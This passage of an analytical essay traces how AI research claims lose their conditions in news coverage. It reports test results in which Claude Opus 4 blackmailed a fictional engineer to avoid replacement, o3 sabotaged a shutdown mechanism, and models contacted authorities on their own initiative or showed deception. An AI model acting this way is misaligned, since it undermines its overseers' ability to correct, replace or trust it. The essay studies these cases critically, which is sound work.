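The contrast between the economy and the bear suggests which claims about AI the results best apply to. Readers can test some claims themselves, such as that a free chatbot gets a certain kind of sum wrong. These claims resemble the bear, and people may discount copies of them reasonably well. Claims about how often a model deceived its testers, or whether it could help someone make a weapon, are closer to the economy, because readers cannot see the evidence and depend on experts to interpret it. The claims that matter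 most for public debate are mostly of this kind.

The experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. Every article and post in the consensus studies named its expert, so a careful reader could notice the repetition. A summary that says a tool "has been found" to make errors names no source, so readers cannot tell whether it repeats a report they have already seen. Valentine counted sixteen places where a single AI announcement can turn up, more copies than any of these studies used. Copies that omit the company's name cannot trigger the levelling off that Connor Desai and colleagues saw.

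In another respect, the experiments may overstate the effect. Participants read about topics they had little reason to care about and answered within minutes. People who follow AI closely often recognise a company's announcement under a new headline, and could discount the repeat even if it doesn't name its source. No experiment seems to have tested such readers.

### How people read unqualified statements

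The chain experiments showed that a copied claim often loses its qualifiers as well as its source. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who had tested how AI summaries broaden scientific findings, worked with three colleagues to study how readers interpret the broadened claims. *Generics in science communication* reports ratings by 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each.

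The experiment used 18 conclusions from leading journals, such as the finding that statins reduce the risk of major heart problems. Each appeared in three versions: unqualified in the present tense, in the past tense, and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

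Overall, people and models judged the unqualified statements to apply more widely than the past-tense ones (by 0.36 points) and the hedged ones (by 0.30). Caution had little effect on credibility. Past-tense statements were rated slightly more credible than unqualified ones, and hedged statements 0.14 points less credible.

Laypeople rated the unqualified statements as applying more widely than psychologists did (by 0.3 points) and than biomedical researchers did (by 0.5). So a scientist may write "statins reduce" and assume that readers will supply the usual limits, when many will not. The models rated the statements as applying even more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek, and also rated them as much more credible.

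The researchers also asked people and chatbots which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the unqualified statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified statement 52% of the time, often explaining that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the humans, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time. That wording tells readers that the claim is uncertain and comes from a study, but not whose study it was.

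The study did not measure which conclusions actually apply widely, so it cannot show that laypeople were wrong and experts right. Fifty answers from ChatGPT-5 show how that one system tends to respond, not how AI models in general would. Rating a sentence is also a different task from writing a summary, although a model that rates broad and narrow claims similarly may well replace a narrow claim with a broad one when it summarizes.

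Most of the broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in the first models they tested came from changes of tense, which may matter less to lay readers than to experts. Psychologists lowered their ratings for past-tense statements by about half a point more than laypeople did. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), readers saw no difference in importance or scope between unqualified and past-tense headlines, but adding the word "some" made findings seem slightly less important and less general. Losing an explicit limit, such as the group or dose tested, is probably more serious for the general public than a change of tense.

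### AI summaries and decisions to buy

Only one of these studies used AI-written text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested whether AI summaries of product reviews change what people want to buy. According to the abstract, people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review.

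*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an announcement from UC San Diego, describes a study of 70 people. It reports that those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is an increase of about 62%, not 32%.

But the researchers had deliberately chosen summaries that drastically changed the tone of a review, for example from negative to positive. Such changes were rare. In an earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the share of all reviews that went from negative or similar to positive was 1.4% to 2.2% across four models. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which three of the models made in 6% to 7% of reviews and the fourth in 21%. So a typical distorted summary from these models would make a product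 sound less attractive. The experiment shows that people's stated choices follow the tone of what they read, but not that AI summaries generally make people buy more.

The buying test was also a late addition. When Alessa and colleagues submitted the paper in July 2025, they stated that it involved no human participants. In the published reviews, the senior reviewer mentions a "pilot study" on decisions, which Alessa and colleagues had described in their reply to criticism.

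The paper's other well-known figure is that models changed the tone of a text in 26.42% of cases. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, then counted the pairs whose labels differed. One reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, so a single label can oversimplify them. The models were GPT-3.5 and five open models, most of them small, so the rate is weak evidence about current products.

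That figure is an average over product reviews and news interviews, as the results for the six models in the draft and in the reply to reviewers show. The average is about 22% for reviews and about 30% for interviews, but UC San Diego's announcement applies the combined figure, rounded to 26.5%, to reviews.

Retellings also obscured what the remaining figure measured. The models wrongly answered roughly 60% of questions on whether news items from after their training were true, a task unrelated to summaries or shopping. The headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* continues "despite alarming 60% hallucination rate", so readers could easily conclude that 60% of the summaries contained made-up information.

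## A risk claim followed from report to headline: the 2025 blackmail test

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages, and by the next day news outlets were reporting on one of the safety tests it described. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

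The testers had also instructed the model to "consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals" and built the scenario so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The best-known figure, blackmail in 84% of runs, comes from a version where the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the old one's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that it did not, but the card gives no figure for that version and no number of runs for either.

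Anthropic described such extreme acts as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. It added that these acts "do not appear to reflect a tendency that is present in ordinary contexts", and that the model nearly always described its actions openly.

The 84% and the word "rare" are compatible. Suppose testers ran fifty situations equally often and only one led to blackmail. The model could blackmail in 84% of runs of that situation and still do so in under 2% of all runs. Neither number would estimate how often the model blackmails in everyday use, because both depend on which situations the testers thought of.

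### What each retelling kept

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* kept the fictional emails and the model's coming replacement, but left out the instruction about long-term consequences and the forced choice. It replaced 84% with "on multiple occasions". It also reported that the model "did start with less drastic efforts", although the card describes those efforts in situations where the model had other options. Its statement that the model "can conceal intentions" doesn't fit the card's finding that the blackmail was open. It better fits the finding by Apollo Research, an outside tester, that an early version of Opus 4 deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied.

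Fortune (2025) preserved much more. Its story included the fictional company, the instruction and the two options, and called the test "highly contrived", but gave the rate only as "most of these scenarios". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* gave the 84% rate and the detail about shared values but left out the forced choice. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the card's own description of the test on his blog, which is the safest way to keep its conditions.

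The headlines were worse than the stories under them. The full headline of Fortune's story, Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair to avoid being shut down* (2025), doesn't indicate that the engineer was invented, and neither does The Decoder's. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) explains the conditions fully in the text, but its headline makes the blackmail sound habitual. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* continues with "84% of rollouts", but few readers would know that "rollouts" means test runs. Of six headlines from these outlets, Axios and the aggregator Improve the News, only the aggregator's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* plainly mentions a test.

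The claim became even shorter on social media. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the posts in *Claude 4 You*. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "you can put it in situations" where the model will attempt blackmail, and that such behaviours were "delicate and difficult to elicit". Another researcher, Aengus Lynch, reported blackmail "across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given" before publishing any results.

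The biggest row was about a different finding in the same card. If a user was clearly doing something terrible, and the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it would often contact the authorities or the press. Bowman first posted that the model would do this "if it thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", and put the warning about telling it to take initiative in a neighbouring post. Because people were quoting the first post out of context, Bowman deleted it and posted a replacement that mentioned the unusual instructions and tools. A post viewed 1.2 million times presented the deletion as breaking news. The first version without the conditions therefore came from the company, as with many of the health press releases, and some people saw the correction as a cover-up.

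AI-written versions also appeared early. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), dated five days after the launch, has a summary labelled "AI generated". *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), published a year later, is an item in a news digest that a language model appears to write. The item is based on a TechCrunch article.

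Here are the four elements of the claim in each version:

| Version | Made by | Source | Conditions | Size | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Human | Anthropic, testing its own model | Fictional company, instruction, only two options | 84% in one version, higher in another | Rare, and apparently not a tendency in ordinary use |
| Axios | Human | Anthropic | Fictional emails, coming replacement | "On multiple occasions" | Stated as fact, with Anthropic's assurance that the model is safe |
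| Fortune | Human | Anthropic | Fictional company, instruction, only two options | "Most of these scenarios" | "Highly contrived" |
| Bowman's post | Human | An Anthropic researcher | "Situations", not described | None | "Difficult to elicit" |
| Lynch's post | Human | "Our findings", not yet published | None | "All frontier models" | Stated as fact |
| OECD summary | Machine | "Research experiments", with no tester named | None beyond "experiments" | None | "Revealed" |
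| *Root-Cause Analysis*, opening | Probably machine | Anthropic, through TechCrunch | Fictional company, adversarial test before release | "Up to 96%" | Stated as fact |

The machine-written versions combined separate results, whereas the journalists mostly left things out. The OECD summary states that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 "have bypassed shutdown commands and even issued blackmail threats". In fact, the research group Palisade had found o3 sabotaging a shutdown mechanism, and Claude had made the threats. The 96% comes from *agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's June 2025 follow-up study of released models, not from the test before release. It is unclear whether the digest or the TechCrunch article behind it confused the two.

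Two examples are too few to show that this is typical of machines. In 2026, another AI-generated entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors*, covered a later study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept both the reference to "high-pressure simulations" and the fact that no real-world harm had occurred.

### Exaggeration or warning?

Many researchers and journalists thought the coverage made far too much of a staged scenario. In *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, Edwards (2025) wrote for Ars Technica that "sensational framing" had hidden the real problem, "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme, notes that the media often picked up such work "in lurid terms". A post that Mowshowitz quotes argues that the test counts against people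 who worry about AI, because they had predicted that models would do such things unprompted, but this was "a role playing exercise designed to goad it".

Others saw a warning that the public needed. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) wrote that worries about rogue AI had been mostly science fiction until the follow-up study, in which essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail. *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests against the objection that these scenarios took hundreds of attempts to develop and barely resemble real use. Cate Hall, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, pointed out that many people now said that of course an AI would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Until recently, that had been a disputed premise in the argument for AI safety.

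The main question is whether the instruction to consider its goals goaded the model. The instruction doesn't tell the model to protect itself, let alone to threaten anyone, and a company might plausibly give an AI agent a similar one. But the testers also supplied the secret and removed every other way out. The follow-up study has some evidence against the role-play objection. The model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real, the opposite of what one would expect if it were only playing along. However, a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this doesn't settle the question.

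The charge of exaggeration is fair for the headlines and for Axios's omissions, but much less so for Fortune's story or the body of HuffPost's. The warning is real, though narrower than the headlines implied. Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in actual use, but advised caution about giving current models access to sensitive information with little human oversight.

### Did Anthropic want the attention?

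After the whistleblowing posts, the entrepreneur Austen Allred posted a meme with a line from the film *The Big Short*, "they're not confessing, they're bragging". The suspicion has some basis, since the result brought a smaller company wide news coverage. But later in the same exchange, Allred said the behaviour was probably an unintended result of too much focus on safety.

The disclosure also had obvious drawbacks for Anthropic. One user wrote that other companies' models might do the same, "But I only KNOW about Anthropic, hence my decision to avoid them." A software developer called Theo got OpenAI's o4-mini to show the whistleblowing behaviour after 15 minutes. Mowshowitz quotes a comparison with a car company that alone publishes how many people its cars kill. That company would look extremely unsafe, although it would have the strongest reason to reduce the number of deaths.

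The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who seldom defends AI companies, argued that people should not attack a company for voluntarily raising an alarm, because anger would only teach Anthropic to keep quiet. He suggested that critics instead ask why OpenAI had not reported similar results, or campaign for government-appointed testers whose findings companies could not withhold. The business professor Ethan Mollick expected more laboratories to hide their results.

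Goldman (2025) shared that worry in the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* and noted that rivals were already less open. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Goldman wanted companies to publish such results and the press to explain them, but concluded that nobody had yet worked out how to do both.

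Yudkowsky's argument is about incentives, so it holds even if Anthropic enjoyed the publicity. Mollick's prediction is hard to check, because outsiders can't see the results a company withholds. Neither is a reason to leave the developer's name out of a story. Readers who know that Anthropic tested its own model can consider both its interest in attention and the damage the result did to its reputation.

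### Into incident databases and risk assessments

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, holds HuffPost's article as report 5267, under its original headline. Readers have to open the report to learn the conditions of the test, because a search by title shows only the claim that the model would blackmail engineers.

The OECD monitor classed its entry as a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, in which harm has occurred. The distinction is sensible, but the entry also lists workers as the affected group and psychological and reputational harm among the harm types, without mentioning that the only worker in the blackmail case was fictional.

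Other lists also depend on the press. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* states that it relies mostly on public reporting and so cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Its makers sort incidents into severity tiers, and Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined what AI risk assessors would learn from news. They argue that journalists are independent of AI companies and can show harms that technical tests miss. The study covered 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o picked out those describing effects of AI, summarised the negative ones and sorted them into the categories of an existing list of AI risks. Checked against human labels, it scored 0.82 for finding the articles and 0.90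 for sorting the harms, where 1 is perfect.

The picture depended on the country. These are the percentages of each country's articles that covered four kinds of risk:

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
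| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Social and economic harm was the most common risk category in American and South African news, while misuse was the most common in the other four countries. Failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to the blackmail test, had their largest share in Israel, at 21.4% of articles.

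In the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. Outlets that a media-rating site classes as right-wing covered misuse in 43.1% of their articles. They covered social and economic harm in 25.7%, compared with 40.2% among outlets just right of centre. Right-wing outlets also covered discrimination more often than left-wing ones (36.1% compared with 24.9%), but their examples included claims that ChatGPT disadvantages conservatives, whereas left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour. The category totals don't show this difference. The right-wing figures are based on only about 460 articles.

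How a study groups risks also affects how prominent each one appears. An earlier version of the study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 27 countries and six kinds of risk, and ranked environmental risks last. The later version combined them with social and economic harm, which was the most common category overall.

The counts measure attention, and the same event can attract many articles. To find search terms, Allaham and colleagues used 2,724 articles about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about five per incident. They excluded sites that distribute press releases, but could not get the text of more than four fifths of the remaining articles, many of them behind paywalls. The argument for using news also depends on its independence, which is weaker when a story's only source is a company's own report. Every story about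 the blackmail test, for example, traces back to Anthropic's card.

### Back into the training data

Language models learn from text on the web, including text about AI. Anthropic's card reports that, in rare contexts, an early version of Opus 4 adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because its training data included transcripts that the company had published. Mowshowitz puts the number of transcripts at about 150,000. Anthropic says it has largely eliminated the behavior. For future documents of this kind, it proposed including a canary string, a distinctive code that lets developers find and exclude them. Mowshowitz objected that this would work only for Anthropic's own data. News stories about the research would not normally contain the code either.

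The blackmail may have a similar origin. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that, for the most part, the training had failed to prevent it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that an AI agent uses. In an unfamiliar situation, the model probably fell back on what it had learned from huge amounts of text in pretraining, the first stage of training, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in stories often do. The researchers think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

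Their evidence is indirect. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained experimental models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with invented stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The drop doesn't prove what caused the blackmail, and the researchers did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it would blackmail less.

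This explanation was also stated with more certainty as it spread. In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it believed the behaviour came from online writing in which AI is evil. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that the company "thinks" so and quoted the words "most likely". But the digest's headline says that science-fiction tropes in the training data "Caused Claude's Blackmail Attempts".

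In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the more direct experiment, training four small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text without most material about AI. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly in one case and well in the other. Some of these documents imitated news articles. The models then answered thousands of questions about situations such as an impending shutdown, choosing between an acceptable action and a harmful one. One set of questions, drawn mostly from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, covered the same situations as the invented documents. The other set came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

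| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which held up in situations that the documents did not cover. The bad examples did little. The rates of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from random choice, and there was no increase on the textbook questions. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the one with the bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The paper's abstract calls the effect of the bad examples "a notable increase", but the results section describes it as modest.

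Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that ordinary writing on the subject makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed news, fiction and safety research together. Neither study isolated journalism, so they don't show whether headlines about blackmail make later models more likely to try it.

The coverage could also make the test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the follow-up study, to ensure the scenario was not in their pretraining data. A model trained since then may have learned from many accounts of the engineer and the affair, and might refuse to blackmail anyone because it recognises the test.

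## Capability claims that lost their evidence: three cases

Anyone who doubted a headline about the blackmail test could open Anthropic's system card the same day. In August 2025, a statistic about companies' use of AI spread worldwide, but readers could get its source only by filling in a request form.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, tried to explain why so few companies profit from generative AI. All four have ties to Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. These are the percentages of organisations that reached each stage:

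| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Tools built or bought for a specific task | 60 | 20 | 5 |

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Of the organisations that piloted such a tool, a quarter succeeded (5% of all organisations, out of the 20% that ran a pilot). Challapally and colleagues calculated the same rate for chatbots and got about 83% (the rounded figures give 80%). For the task-specific tools, they instead reported a "95% failure rate", which counts the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

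They also used the 5% for several different things. In their summary, 95% of organisations "are getting zero return", and then 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are earning millions. Later, 5% of custom tools reach production, and 5% of enterprises have AI integrated into their workflows at scale. The table counts organisations, so it cannot support a statement about pilots. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now running at scale. Those totals could have given a true failure rate, but the report does not include them.

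On 18 August 2025, a Fortune newsletter reported that "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" (Estrada, 2025, *MIT report*). The MIT study itself used the words "pilots" and "failure", so the headline matched the researchers' wording but not what they had measured. As with many of the health press releases, the error was in the source before any journalist saw it.

Fortune introduced one error, according to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The magazine described the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. The 150 resembles the report's 153 survey responses, but the origin of the 350 is unclear. Wiblin says dozens of outlets copied these numbers and Fortune never corrected them. The Roaming Pigs blog post *Why 95% of AI Pilots Fail* presents them as the report's own.

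Other retellings changed the unit again or altered the claim about spending. The text of Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) correctly repeats the report's summary about businesses, but the headline is about investments. Challapally and colleagues had mentioned $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI without giving a period. Atomic Object's *95% of AI Projects Fail. Here's What That Number Really Means*, a software company's blog post, changed this to $30–40 billion "annually", and daily.dev's summary of that post, *95% of AI Projects Fail. Here's What That Really Means*, changed it to "wasted annual investment". Each change is small, but the last version counts the entire sum as wasted every year, including whatever the successful 5% spent.

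A more favourable finding in the same report has the same problem with units. Workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Estrada's outlet, Fortune (2025), covered this a day after the first story, and Wiblin thinks it should have been the headline. But a chart in the report labels the 90% as the share of employees, not of companies. If the 90% does refer to companies, a company would presumably count even if only one of its workers used a chatbot.

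### How good is the corrected figure?

In a 2026 critique, Wiblin calculated that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and compared the 95% figure to claiming that nearly all users of a dating app have failing marriages when most have never been on a date. The arithmetic is right, but the new figure is very imprecise. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin believes, then about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

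Wiblin also overstates the result by writing that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit". The quarter is a share of organisations, each of which may have run several pilots, and a productivity gain was enough for an organisation to be included. The six-month limit in Wiblin's definition of success comes from the report's appendix, which defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable results.

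The report is also inconsistent about deployment rates. Challapally and colleagues wrote that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. If so, at least about a third of projects were deployed overall, which is hard to reconcile with 5% or even 25%. But their table labels the same numbers "% of Deployments", which would make them shares of all deployments rather than success rates.

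The projects also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so even a perfect survey from that period would not show how often companies succeed with AI now.

Readers also needed to know about the researchers' interests. Challapally and colleagues concluded that companies need AI agents that remember and learn, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would supply them. The only reviewer they list, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the four people named on the cover. Wiblin thinks the name "MIT" explains much of the statistic's success. The name suggested a peer-reviewed study by specialists in business research.

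The digest of Wiblin's critique loses most of this. PulseAugur's *MIT AI study's 95% failure rate debunked as media misinterpretation*, written by gemini-2.5-flash-lite, names 80,000 Hours and keeps the 5%, the 80% and the demanding definition of success. But it drops the words "custom, task-specific", wrongly implying that 80% of organisations had never piloted any AI tools, when half had piloted chatbots. It also leaves out the quarter, the small sample and the researchers' interests. It adds that few new projects could meet the definition of success, although Wiblin was impressed that so many had. The headline attributes the mistake to the media, while Wiblin had pointed out that the researchers made it too. People who read only the digest would learn that the 95% is wrong, but not what figure should replace it.

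The correction had still not displaced the 95% figure by the end of 2025. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025), published three months after the Fortune story, reported an objection from Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, that the researchers never explained how they reached the number. But the article kept the number in its headline and gave the wrong month for the report. By the time of Wiblin's critique, people regularly cited the statistic to argue that AI is overhyped.

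### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 people at OpenAI were using GPT-5 on them. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim about its success grew over a few social media posts, starting with a modest one. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote about ten problems "listed as open", with "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades".

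Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, so Sellke's phrase was true, though few readers would have known whose list it was or what "open" meant there. Weil's phrase was false. A person introduced the error in a single step, by describing the problems instead of the list. This made old research sound new, whereas GPT-6 and Claude tended to make new research sound old in Zyskind's tests.

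eWeek and The Decoder quote even the correction differently. In eWeek, Bloom calls Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and in The Decoder, "a dramatic misinterpretation". The first suggests that Weil misled people, and the second that Weil misunderstood. eWeek quotes more of the reply, so its wording is probably accurate.

Weil deleted the post, and within days the press was covering the mistake instead of the supposed breakthrough. This correction worked much faster than the one for the 95% figure because Bloom had a name, a public list and the knowledge to check the claim. No outsider could check the 95% figure in the same way, because the 52 organisations behind it were anonymous.

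But some of the coverage went too far the other way. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson also wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them "as its own". In Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and Weil's post misrepresented them. Olson's version shifts the blame from an executive to the software. It also hides the model's useful result of finding solutions in the literature that the list's maintainer did not know about.

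AI has solved some Erdős problems, so the episode is no guide to what it can prove. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that they were among the first open mathematical problems AI solved, and that one of them produced the first unequivocal "wow" moment for AI in mathematics. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) described the problems as a central proving ground for the biggest technology companies, and the solutions as a series of "PR coups".

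Bloom has since helped to build a stricter test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 of the 652 problems still open on the site and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

That 3% could easily become the next misleading statistic. The problems were still open after many people had tried AI on the collection, Bloom chose them partly for their difficulty, and more might have been solved with a larger budget. A headline such as "AI fails 97% of Erdős problems" would leave out all of this. The computer check rules out wrong proofs, but it cannot prevent the 2025 mistake of overlooking a published solution. To catch those, the benchmark still relies on Bloom's knowledge of the literature.

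### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its best-known graph in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The graph plots leading AI models by release date and "time horizon", and both enthusiasts and sceptics have misread it. METR calculates a model's horizon in four steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first set had 170 tasks, and the later one has about 230.
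2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages their successful times. For some tasks, including most of the longest, it has only estimates.
3. It has the AI attempt each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.

If t is the human time and p the AI's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

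where a and b differ for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(a/b). Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and b is 0.6. The curve predicts that it will succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 65% of 2.5-hour tasks and 35% of ten-hour tasks. So a "five-hour" model fails at many shorter tasks and completes some much longer ones.

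The averages also hide large differences between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the hours mean

Nine months after the paper came out, METR (2026) published a list, written by one of the paper's main authors, of ways people misunderstand the horizon. According to the list, the hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work by itself, and AI agents usually finish successful attempts several times faster than people do. A company also can't assume that it can hand over any task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

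The condition that retellings lose most easily is the 50% success rate. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* defines the horizon as the length of task a model can "reliably complete", then gives the success rate as 50% in the next sentence. Even Epoch AI, whose staff know the subject well, describes the horizon in *METR Time Horizons* as the longest task a model can complete. PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*, a summary of METR's clarifications by gemini-2.5-flash-lite, correctly explains that the horizon does not measure how long a model can work independently and that it has wide margins of error, but leaves out the 50%.

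Another lost condition is the type of work. METR found that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The human testers had little background knowledge of each task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer, not an experienced employee, could do in two hours. Soon after the graph appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had applied the result to tasks in general, which the paper had not done. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* makes a similar point about people who thought METR had predicted that AI could do a month of any remote worker's job within five years.

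### Levels and trends

The trend in METR's graph is more reliable than the horizon in hours that people usually quote for a single model. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 literally. AI Productivity's account of the post presented the two estimates as a move "From 5-Hour Tasks to 12-Hour Tasks in 10 Weeks", although their intervals overlap a great deal.

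The confidence intervals grew because METR was running out of hard tasks. In March 2026 METR said the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty, since none of the 230 tasks took a person more than 30 hours. In May it added a notice to the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

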